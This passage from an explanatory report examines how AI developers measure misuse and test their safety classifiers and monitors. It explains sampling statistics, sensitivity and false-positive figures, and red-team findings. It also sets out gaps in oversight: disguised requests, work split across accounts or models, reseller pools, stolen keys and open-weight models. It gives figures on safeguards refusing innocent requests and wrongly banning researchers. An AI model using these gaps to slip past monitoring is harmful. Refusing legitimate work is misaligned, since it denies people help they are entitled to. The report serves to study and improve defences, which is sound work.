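The estimates depend heavily on the unit. Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among users as among messages, possibly because most messages from someone in a crisis are about other things. The two figures for suicide also use different criteria. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

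Small percentages become large numbers at this scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied them by roughly 800 million weekly users to get 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal thinking. Any error in a percentage is multiplied by the same number, so if the true share for psychosis and mania were 0.05%, the estimate for that group would be 160,000 people lower.

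OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the figures significantly, that the categories overlap, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It gives no margin of error. It says it accepts some false alarms to detect more real cases, and these false alarms would inflate the estimates unless it corrected for them. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's answers were good, not whether the users were in crisis.

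Other researchers have already applied OpenAI's rates to other chatbots to estimate a total for the whole industry, in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which acknowledges the risk of doing so. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025, so the total depends increasingly on platforms that OpenAI did not measure. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026.

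In an October 2025 OpenAI publication, Nimmo and colleagues estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than to carry them out. "Up to" means this is the top of a range. The ratio also doesn't show how many scam checks or scam requests there were, because three million checks and one million requests give the same ratio as three thousand and one thousand.

Labelling errors could badly distort this ratio. Someone who wants to check a suspicious message usually says so, while a scammer may ask only for a translation. Nimmo and colleagues place translation in a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or abusive. Suppose OpenAI correctly labels 90% of the checks but only 30% of the scam requests. If the two were equally common, OpenAI would count three checks for every scam request.

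Research from 2026 uses larger samples but doesn't measure how common misuse is. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to estimate how often the models misbehave. The sample excludes business and API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People planning misuse may well be more likely to use temporary chats or refuse to share their data, so an estimate of misuse from this sample would probably be too low.

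Public chat logs give much higher figures. In *RAW* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, the share of "risky" conversations in one large collection ranges from 5.7% for an early Claude model to 34.2% for Vicuna-33b, an open model. It is 10.2% for Vicuna-13b, a smaller model in the same family. The study uses a loose threshold, counting any conversation with a risk score above 0.01 as risky. Tamkin and colleagues found that this collection has more conversations than Claude.ai in which people deliberately test a model's limits. None of these percentages can be used as the base rate of misuse on a commercial service.

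### When a random sample contains no misuse

A random sample can contain no misuse even though misuse exists. If a share *p* of all conversations involves misuse, the chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations are all innocent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case in more than 95% of samples. Solving the equation gives a simple rule, known as the rule of three:

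upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of conversations checked

If a sample of 100,000 conversations contains no misuse, the upper bound on the misuse rate is 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%. A service with a billion conversations could therefore still have up to 30,000 cases.

The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every case of misuse in the sample. If they recognise only half, the rate they can detect is half the true rate, so the bound on the true rate doubles to 6 in 100,000. In general, the developer has to divide the bound by the sensitivity of its labelling, which is the share of misuse cases that reviewers recognise.

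| Random conversations checked, none labelled as misuse | Cases still possible in a billion conversations | The same, if labelling catches half of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 300 | 600 |

These numbers are upper limits, not estimates, and the true number could be zero. But they show why random sampling suits common kinds of misuse, such as spam, better than the most serious kinds. If ten conversations in a billion involved serious work on a biological weapon, a developer would have to check about 300 million at random to have a 95% chance of including one.

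*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often Ash, a mental-health chatbot, fails to offer crisis resources to someone at risk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations and found no failures, which gives an upper bound of 0.5%. The lead author works for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

Those 600 conversations were randomly sampled from a set of 20,000 in which the researchers had already found three failures. To find them, a language model picked out possible cases, and clinicians reviewed those that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. The random sample contained none of the three, as expected, since three in 20,000 is only 0.015%.

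The upper bound of 0.5% is also less reassuring than it sounds. It is a share of all conversations, but only six of the 600 involved any risk of suicide or self-harm, so Ash could have failed in only those six. The same calculation for six conversations gives an upper bound of 39%. A report of "no harmful answers in 100,000 random conversations" would have the same problem if only a handful of them contained a harmful request.

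### Sampling suspicious traffic more heavily

Developers can learn more from the same amount of reviewing by sampling suspicious traffic more heavily and then adjusting the estimate to account for this, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose a classifier gives 10,000 of a million conversations high risk scores and the other 990,000 low ones, and reviewers have time to read 10,000. The developer draws 2,000 at random from the high-risk group and 8,000 from the low-risk group.

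| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Misuse found | Conversations each one represents | Estimated misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 2,000 | 120 | 5 | 600 |
| Low risk | 990,000 | 8,000 | 4 | 123.75 | 495 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 124 | | 1,095 |

Reviewers found misuse in 124 of 10,000 conversations, or 1.24%. Using that figure as the base rate would greatly overestimate misuse, because high-risk conversations make up 20% of the sample but only 1% of traffic. Reweighting the sample to match overall traffic gives an estimate of 1,095 per million conversations, or 0.11%.

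The margin of error on the total is about 500 either way. Nearly all of it comes from the low-risk group, where each case that reviewers find adds almost 124 to the estimate. An ordinary random sample of 10,000 would probably contain about 11 cases and give a margin of around 650. Stratifying reduces the margin only modestly because the classifier in this example gives low scores to nearly half of all misuse. The gain would be larger with a better classifier.

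A developer that skipped the low-risk group because 8,000 reviews turned up only four cases would miss 495 of the estimated 1,095 cases and have no way of knowing it. Anthropic's sweep has this limitation because it covered only traffic that Anthropic already considered suspicious.

Pinterest uses a more gradual version, in which the chance of selecting an image or other item rises with its number of views and its risk score. To calculate prevalence, Pinterest divides each item's contribution by that chance, so sampling risky content more often doesn't inflate the result. It also adds a small constant to every risk score so that even content the classifier rates as harmless can enter the sample. Pinterest uses the risk scores only to choose which items to check, not to label them.

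Dobi and colleagues report that prevalence measured this way correlates only weakly with confirmed reports from users. An AI developer might likewise find that the base rate of misuse changes quite differently from its number of bans.

### Correcting for labelling mistakes

The share of conversations that a developer labels as misuse also includes false positives and leaves out the misuse that the labelling missed:

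observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate labels 0.15% of a random sample of conversations as misuse. The corrected rate is (0.0015 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.056%. Almost two thirds of the conversations labeled as misuse were innocent.

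The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate were 0.08% in this example, the true rate of misuse would be 0.078%. At a false positive rate of 0.12%, the true rate would be 0.033%, and at 0.15% the sample would provide no evidence of misuse. To measure a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points, the developer would have to check the model's labels on about 96,000 conversations known to be innocent.

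Mistakes about sensitivity usually matter less when misuse is rare. If sensitivity in the example were 60% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise from 0.056% to 0.083%. That is still a serious error for a developer that wants to know how much misuse it misses, and sensitivity is hard to measure because real cases are scarce. In the study of Ash, the screening model detected all six confirmed cases in the random sample, but with so few cases, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%. Stamatis and colleagues therefore estimate between 3 and about 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations.

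Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally. It applies the correction once false positives reach about a tenth of the measured level, or when the labelling error is large enough to look like a real trend. False positives push the estimate upwards when violations are rare, so Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect until staff have relabelled the same items and specialists have reviewed the most important ones.

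The correction works only if the model makes mistakes at the same rate on the test examples as on real traffic. Pinterest tries to ensure this by testing on a random part of the daily sample. An AI developer could do the same, but people who misuse AI try to look innocent, so the human reviewers whose answers are treated as correct may miss the same misuse that the model misses, and the correction can't fix those errors.

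### No reported misuse on Anthropic's strongest models

Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, a distillation campaign, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. The rule of three doesn't give an upper bound on the rate of misuse here, because the cases came from investigations, not from a random sample of conversations with those models.

The choice of cases is probably less of a problem here than elsewhere, because Anthropic would surely have considered misuse of its strongest models notable enough to publish. In the chapter on hacking, Anthropic also states more broadly that it found no malicious activity on these models. But it could have found none for several reasons.

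Anthropic's safeguards may have worked. The best evidence is the distillation campaign in which the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic says its safeguards degraded the attempts until Zhipu gave up. Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker. A second example is the bird flu researcher who worked only with Anthropic's weakest models. In both cases, the safeguards seem to have moved the misuse to other models without stopping it, so Anthropic could have no cases of misuse on Fable and still have just as many overall.

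Limited access is another explanation for Mythos, but not for Fable, which is generally available. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and it points out that the general public can't use them.

Fable may also have had too few users for a case to be likely. Suppose Anthropic published 30 cases and misuse was equally common on all its models. If Fable accounted for 5% of use, the chance of seeing no Fable cases would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the result would show little. If it accounted for 20%, the chance would be about 0.1%, and low use would be a very poor explanation.

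How long a model has been available matters for the same reason. Fable 5 came out partway through the period that Anthropic's report covers, and some users take months to begin misusing a model. The Russian drone team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but did not start the weapons work until mid-May. Anthropic may not have had enough time to find similar projects on Fable 5.

Finally, Anthropic may have missed cases, including some among customers whose conversations it can't inspect. If the users best at hiding their intentions are also the most interested in the strongest models, misuse would be harder to detect on Fable than on Haiku.

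Each explanation would leave different traces in Anthropic's records.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Safeguards block misuse | About as many attempts per million conversations as on Opus, but few that succeed |
| Safeguards drive people to other models | Few attempts, and accounts that change models after a blocked request |
| Restricted access | Little misuse on Mythos, but a normal rate on Fable |
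| Fewer users | A normal rate of misuse, but few conversations |
| Less time | Cases that begin to appear at the same age as they did for earlier models |
| Missed cases | Misuse in a random sample that Anthropic's detectors had not flagged |

Anthropic could test most of these by drawing equally large random samples from Fable and Opus, including blocked requests, and labelling them by the same rule. Suppose reviewers found 40 misuse attempts in 100,000 Opus conversations. If they found about 40 in the Fable sample too, nearly all of them blocked, the safeguards would explain the lack of reported cases. If they found only two, people would be avoiding Fable or using it for other things. If Fable had helped with many of its 40 and no detector had flagged them, the lack of reported cases would reflect a failure of detection.

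## Tests of the detectors

A count of bans can't show how much misuse the detectors miss, and a random sample of traffic usually contains too few serious cases to measure it. Developers therefore also test their detectors on requests they know to be harmful. Most published sensitivity figures come from these tests and apply only to misuse that resembles the test cases.

### Ways to test a detector

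Reviewers usually test a classifier on a labelled test set: they collect conversations, decide which ones are misuse, and run the classifier on all of them. The share of the misuse it flags is its sensitivity, or recall. This is one of the three meanings of "detection rate", but it leaves out misuse in conversations the developer can't inspect.

A test set can't show what share of a detector's flags would be correct in real use, because its makers choose how many harmful cases it contains. The hypothetical classifier in the funnel example, whose flags were correct about 7% of the time, would reach 99% on a test set that was half misuse.

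A developer can also have staff or contractors open test accounts and pose as people seeking prohibited help, without telling the reviewers. It then counts how many of the accounts it bans. This again gives the share of misuse caught, but for the whole process, including human review and any gaps in coverage. These tests tend to use few accounts, so the estimates are imprecise. If the developer bans 40 of 50 test accounts, the best estimate is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

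Developers also pay outside testers to look for weaknesses. They change their approach until something works or time runs out, so the share of their requests that succeed isn't a detection rate in any of the three senses. Their results show whether a weakness exists and roughly how long it takes to find. OpenAI noted in 2025 that most expert testers can't judge how harmful an answer about biology is, and most biologists have little experience attacking models, so it pairs the two for the most sophisticated biology tests.

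Finally, reviewers can read a random sample of the conversations that no detector flagged. They use the misuse they find to estimate how much the detectors missed in total, then compare that with the confirmed flags to estimate the share of real misuse that the detectors catch. None of the other methods looks for real misuse that nobody has noticed.

### OpenAI's results for biology and hacking

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. In the card for its GPT-5.6 models, released in 2026, OpenAI reports how much of its own test set the monitoring system flagged.

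| Share of test cases flagged | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |

The system missed about one in 19 biology cases and one in five cyber cases. These figures measure sensitivity, and OpenAI gives no false positive rate with them.

The test set mixes borderline or plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and artificial examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not seen in use. Subject experts and OpenAI employees checked the examples. OpenAI made the test difficult on purpose, so the system might do better on ordinary misuse. But the real cases are ones that OpenAI had already found, so they don't include misuse that nobody noticed, and the system probably does worse on that.

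The results also show how much two checks can overlap in what they miss. If the prompt check and the answer check made unrelated mistakes, flagging a case whenever either check did would have caught about 95% of the cyber cases (1 − 0.251 × 0.202). OpenAI's whole system caught 80.6%, barely more than the answer check alone. If OpenAI ran both checks on the same cases and combined them this way, most cases that got past one check also got past the other, and anyone who assumed that the checks failed independently would greatly overestimate the protection.

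OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test set of the same kind for a newer model. It also includes an outside test by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. SecureBio tested the model together with its safeguards, measuring both refusing too little and refusing too much. OpenAI ran a similar test on the model alone.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
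| SecureBio: innocent requests refused | 1% | 4.7% |
| OpenAI: severe requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: innocent requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% |

In both tests, Astra refused more harmful requests and more innocent ones than Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models. But SecureBio found that Sol answered about a third of the harmful requests, while OpenAI measured an unsafe-answer rate of about 6%. The two organisations probably chose different requests and judged the answers by different standards. SecureBio also noted that Sol's answers varied a good deal in how risky they were, so Sol didn't necessarily give dangerous answers to a third of the requests.

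If 100 of a million biology requests were harmful, SecureBio's figures suggest that Astra's stricter safeguards would refuse about 17 more harmful requests than Sol's, and about 37,000 more innocent ones. The real number of extra innocent requests refused may be lower, because test writers often choose innocent requests that look suspicious.

Some published percentages could be mistaken for detection rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber tests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for Sol. These are refusals by the model itself, so they don't measure whether the monitors noticed the person asking. Comparisons with older models can also overstate the new model's improvement. In the system card, OpenAI says that earlier models do worse on a fixed set of such tests partly because it built the set to defeat them.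 To check that Astra hadn't only learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of those tests from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

Outside testing gave less reassuring results than the percentages. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds. OpenAI reports that in every round the institute found ways to defeat the cyber safeguards across many tasks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to close the specific gaps before release, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones. An attacker would probably need longer than the institute's testers, who could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions.

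Four private organisations later tested Astra and found no weakness that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Astra may well be harder to get past, but the testers and criteria were different, and OpenAI itself found new weaknesses in Astra, which it then addressed. OpenAI also keeps releasing models, and its *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for GPT-6 Cyber, so none of these figures stays current for long.

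### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic published both kinds of error for its own classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from January 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and prohibited content. A model uses it to generate artificial examples for training the classifiers. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The share of real traffic that Claude refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%.

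Outside testers also spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an earlier version. None found a single method that worked on most of the target questions and gave answers as detailed as those of an unprotected model. But that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the paper's best result against human testers and its low refusal rate come from different systems.

A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a system that screens all traffic with classifiers that need little computation and passes suspicious exchanges to ones that need more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. This rate is very low and, because nearly all traffic is innocent, close to the false positive rate. Ten million conversations would still produce around 5,000 refusals.

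### When misuse is rare

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations and 100 of them are misuse. A classifier with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 95 of the 100, along with about 10,000 of the other 9,999,900. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,100 flags are correct. A developer that banned every flagged user would ban more than 100 innocent people for each person who had misused the service.

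A second stage of review changes this. Suppose a slower, more careful model checks every flag and confirms 80% of the real cases and 1% of the innocent ones.

| | After the classifier | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Real misuse flagged | 95 | 76 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.9% | 43% |
| Misuse missed | 5 | 24 |

Human reviewers now have to read about 176 conversations instead of 10,100, but the system's overall sensitivity has fallen from 95% to 76%, so it misses almost five times as much misuse. A developer that published only the classifier's score would give a misleading picture of the whole system.

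The second stage may also do worse than a general test suggests. Innocent conversations that the classifier flags, such as a virologist's questions about a dangerous virus, are unusually suspicious, so the second stage is likely to wrongly confirm them more often than it would ordinary conversations. If it wrongly confirmed 5% of them, only 13% of the remaining flags would be correct.

The number of false alarms a developer can accept depends on what follows a flag. Blocking one answer briefly delays an innocent user, but a ban can make them lose years of work, so it makes sense to block on weaker evidence than a ban would need. OpenAI works roughly this way with GPT-5.6. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology or hacking, harmful or not, and a second model decides which answers to block. Any review of the account comes later. The 94.8% for biology covers the first two steps together,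 so it already accounts for cases that the second model wrongly cleared. It doesn't show how often OpenAI then acts against the user.

To check its 95% against real traffic, the developer in the example could review a random sample of 100,000 conversations that the classifier had not flagged. With only five missed cases among almost 10 million conversations, the reviewers would almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, there could still be up to 300 missed cases. Since the classifier caught 95, its true sensitivity could be as low as 24%. To show that it was at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read around 2.5 million conversations and find no misuse. For the rarest kinds of misuse, developers therefore have to rely largely on artificial tests.

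### From test cases to real users

Someone who wants to cause serious harm usually needs more than one answer, which should help the developer detect them. OpenAI's biology safeguards rely on this. The company is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer because it expects an attacker to need repeated help with their own specific problems. For cyberattacks, it estimates that serious help takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges.

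A test on single messages can't show how likely a detector is to catch someone who sends many. If a detector catches 20% of harmful messages, and each message's chance of being caught is independent of the others, someone who sends 20 has about a 1% chance of getting all of them through (0.8²⁰). But a person who has found a way to make one request look innocent will probably use it again, and a detector that misses the first message is then likely to miss the rest. In the worst case, the chance of catching this person stays at 20% however many messages they send. Real cases presumably lie somewhere between these two.

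Some harmful projects, like the dating-app network, contain no harmful message. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". Even a detector with perfect sensitivity on single conversations would miss this. OpenAI has widened the context its monitors consider for users it already considers high-risk, which helps with those users but not with people who never arouse suspicion.

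Intent causes a similar difficulty. Nimmo and colleagues say a "meaningful share" of the threat activity OpenAI sees falls in their gray zone. To decide whether such cases are misuse, the people who label a test set may have to rely on context that the classifier won't have. They could also leave these cases out, which would raise the score without improving the detector.

Test cases also stay the same while attackers change. Anthropic writes that sophisticated and persistent groups continuously test its safeguards. OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 shows how quickly a score can become obsolete. Its automated search for weaknesses used more than 700,000 GPU hours. The best general method it found solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. That zero applies only to the method OpenAI had defended against and doesn't measure the success rate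 of attackers in general, especially as the AI Security Institute kept finding other methods.

Real users also differ from test cases in ways that make detection easier. Many are careless or unskilled, and few will put in the effort of a paid specialist who has access to the monitor's reasoning. A detector could therefore catch nearly all clumsy misuse but very little skilled misuse. Its average sensitivity might be high, because clumsy users are probably more common, but it would miss most of the dangerous cases.

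### Misuse outside the classifier's target

A detector can also miss misuse because the developer did not design it to flag that kind of request. Anthropic, for example, deliberately let venom and toxin research through its biology classifier. A test set built from the classifier's own rules would leave out such requests or label them as innocent, so allowing them would not lower the classifier's score.

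Suppose a classifier catches 95 of 100 attempts by novices to get help with known weapons, but none of 100 attempts by experts to design new toxins. Its detection rate is 95% for the first category but 47.5% for biological misuse as a whole, which is what most readers would take a figure for "biology" to mean.

Anthropic has a good reason for the narrow target, since a classifier broad enough to stop the two researchers in these cases would also stop many harmless researchers. Other safeguards then have to stop the misuse that the classifier misses, and regional bans do so only in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

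OpenAI's present safeguards for biology also concentrate on novices who want to make a known threat. To prepare for models that could help an expert develop a new one, OpenAI wrote six further test tasks with advice from outside specialists. It reports that its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that testers used in attempting these tasks. It calls this an early result and is still adding scenarios. The figure suggests that a detector can also cover novel threats, at least those the developer has thought of.

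### Wrongful flags

Users flagged by mistake rarely appear in the developers' reports, and most evidence about them comes from their own complaints. One complaint that attracted wide attention in October 2026 came from a security researcher who uses the name log4j. The researcher had posted about gaining full control of their own Samsung television to see what data it collected. According to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, OpenAI disabled the researcher's account about two days later, on 23 October. OpenAI's email gave "Cyber Abuse" as the reason, without naming a specific activity, and offered an appeal.

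The researcher denies using OpenAI's models to find or exploit security flaws, and says they only reverse-engineered software on their own machine. Reverse engineering means taking a finished program apart to learn how it works, which both attackers and defenders do. Kiến Thức, another Vietnamese news site, reported that OpenAI had not confirmed by 28 October which activity led to the ban, so the ban may have been unrelated to the television.

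Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, responded on X. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that he called such blocks largely accidental, said OpenAI was fixing the problem, and added that users should not lose their accounts merely for reverse-engineering devices. His reply is stronger evidence than the complaint, because an employee had little reason to admit a fault that didn't exist. But it was not a formal company statement, and he was describing the restrictions in general, so it doesn't settle whether this ban was a mistake.

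OpenAI had warned of such errors weeks earlier. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it wrote that its systems might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't appear directly related to cybersecurity. The warning did not mention bans.

Other users told similar stories after log4j's post. One said OpenAI had rejected an appeal in less than an hour with a form letter, while another said repeated appeals had restored an account in about 20 minutes. CafeF notes that nobody has verified these stories and that OpenAI has published no figures on bans of this kind.

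False alarms can also drive away people whose work makes the internet safer. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK that overly cautious safeguards gave him more reason to invest in his own hardware and other models. He had already used GLM 5.3, an open model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

### Trusted access as a remedy

OpenAI mainly responds to wrongful flags by verifying who users are. It concedes that acting against whole accounts is "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain", and it has expanded programmes that give vetted users more freedom. Trusted Access for Cyber is open to security specialists and organisations, while Trusted Access for Biology Research is open only to organisations. OpenAI still monitors use in both programmes and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

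OpenAI measured how Daybreak Blue, a level of access for verified defenders, changed the share of cyber tasks that Astra completed. The share rose from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept attacks, which show that attackers could use a flaw and so help defenders decide what to repair first. It rose from 7.4% to 76.9% for exercises that simulate an attack with the target's permission. With this access, Astra still completed only 3.5% of a set of advanced cyber requests that went beyond the programme's purpose.

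OpenAI's policy is to block most of this work for unverified users, so a classifier that stops an honest researcher may be doing what OpenAI intended. The low figures for ordinary users therefore do not measure false positives in the usual sense. A false positive rate counts only mistakes under the developer's own rules. If those rules are broad, the rate can be very low even though the safeguards stop a lot of legitimate work.

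Trusted access can also improve precision without any change to the detector. If 4,000 of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example came from security researchers, and the developer moved all of those researchers to a separate programme, about 6,100 flags would remain, including the same 95 real cases. Precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.6%.

The remedy depends on who gets into Daybreak. CafeF reports that applicants aren't guaranteed a place, and it is unclear whether log4j had applied. Independent researchers may find it harder to prove their purpose than employees of a known company. Verification also makes a trusted account more valuable to steal, because an attacker who took it over would face weaker restrictions and their requests would look much like the work that OpenAI had approved. OpenAI lists compromised accounts and work outside the approved scope among the programme's risks,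 and it requires individual members of Daybreak Blue to turn on stronger account security.

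## Misuse the developer cannot see, and evidence from outside

Tests of detectors leave out misuse that never reaches the detector. Some of it happens on another company's model or on a private machine. In other cases the developer sees the requests but links them to the wrong person.

| Gap | What the developer sees of the activity | What it knows about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Part: each request as it passes, at most | The customer, but not always the customer's own users |
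| Reseller | The requests, mixed with those of strangers | The reseller's accounts only |
| Stolen access key | The requests | The victim's name instead of the attacker's |
| Work split between companies | Its own share | Whatever that share reveals |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | Nothing | Nothing |

### Where developers lose sight of misuse

Under zero data retention, a classifier may still score each request as it arrives, because scoring doesn't require a stored copy. But investigators who become suspicious later have no earlier conversations to read, so they would struggle to recognise a project that looks harmful only over several weeks. After Anthropic banned the operator of the chikungunya platform, the platform's researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

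A zero-retention label doesn't guarantee that a provider keeps no data. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* describes an experiment by the security researcher HD Moore, who planted secret web addresses and login details in nearly 2 million requests to AI services. About two thirds of the requests sent to one Chinese laboratory's models with a "no data collection" or zero-retention setting led the laboratory's systems to contact the planted addresses. This result doesn't show that other developers break their promises.

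When people buy access through a reseller, the developer can see their activity but not who they are. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes one such service, which researchers at Okta, an identity-security company, investigated. Customers pay 5% to 15% of the official price, and the service sends their requests to Anthropic through a pool of accounts. A configuration error revealed that the service had 881 users, 872 of them active.

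Anthropic would see one account making requests for several unrelated people, and perhaps one person's requests spread over several accounts. This weakens any detection method that depends on an account's history. The service's operator can read every prompt and may have a record of who asked for what, but Anthropic doesn't have that record. The 881 users aren't a count of misuse, since people also use such services to save money or to get around access restrictions.

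Some customers of these services never reach the model they pay for. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers. A customer who used this service for fraud would believe Claude had helped, and might say so on a forum, even though Anthropic never received the request.

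A stolen access key also makes the thief's activity appear under someone else's account. The key is a code that lets software use a model, with the usage billed to the key's owner. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used one victim's key for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. If the developer blocked the key, its records would show an intervention against a customer who had done nothing wrong.

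Someone with stolen access to an AI model may use it for weeks before anyone intervenes. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker used a key belonging to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for about three weeks. METR put the value of the credits involved at about $600,000. Infor.pl's Polish article *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) says that providers treat requests made with stolen access as ordinary use and bill the customer.

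When someone spreads misuse across several developers' models, each developer sees only part of it. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* reports that the security company Acronis found one operator who had connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools. The operator's infrastructure supported activity against emergency services and government systems in Taiwan and universities in Thailand. If ten developers had each handled a tenth of that work, each might have seen only an ordinary programming question or a routine scan.

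Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. As Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains, users can then remove the safety controls and run the model without a commercial provider. The developer cannot see what users do with the model on their own machines.

Attackers can also run such models on machines they have broken into. SiliconANGLE reports that Google linked a suspected case to UNC6508, its label for an allegedly China-linked group. The group appears to have installed open-weight models inside victims' cloud systems, where no AI company monitors the requests. Detection then depended more on the victim's cloud security, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*.

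### When misuse moves elsewhere

Displacement, the movement of misuse from one model to another, can lower one developer's count without lowering the total. Suppose people make 1,000 misuse attempts a month on developer A's service, and A catches 60% of them. A then strengthens its safeguards, and half of the attempts move, 300 to developer B, which catches 40%, and 200 to open-weight models on private machines.

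| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on A | 1,000 | 500 |
| Attempts on B | 0 | 300 |
| Attempts on private machines | 0 | 200 |
| **All attempts** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Caught by A | 600 | 300 |
| Caught by B | 0 | 120 |
| **All attempts caught** | **600** | **420** |

Developer A could truthfully report that detected misuse had halved. A and B's combined total of detected misuse would fall by 30%, even though people were attempting as much misuse as before. The number of undetected attempts would rise from 400 to 580.

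Safeguards that push misuse onto other models may still reduce the harm it does. A study by the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, reported in Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, estimates that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. Someone who has to switch to an open-weight model may therefore work with a weaker one for that long, and some people will give up. But those who move to another company's leading model, as Zhipu did after failing with Fable, may lose very little.

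Measuring displacement would require following the same people from one service to another. A developer usually sees only that an account has become inactive, which could also mean that the user has stopped or opened a new account under another name.

### What people say on criminal forums

Outside researchers can look for misuse where developers have no records, such as on criminal forums. The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans*, discussion of AI grew by 45% over that period. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and Bitsight concludes that skilled attackers are moving towards them. This is consistent with attackers being displaced from commercial services, but better open models would attract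 attention even if nobody had left those services.

General growth in forum activity doesn't explain the rise in AI talk, because Bitsight found that mentions of ransomware on the same forums fell by 49% and mentions of phishing by 8.5%. The ratio of AI mentions to ransomware mentions nearly tripled (1.45 ÷ 0.51 = 2.8), but much of that change came from the fall in ransomware talk. Bitsight attributes part of the fall to police takedowns and moves to closed channels, so it doesn't necessarily mean that there was less ransomware.

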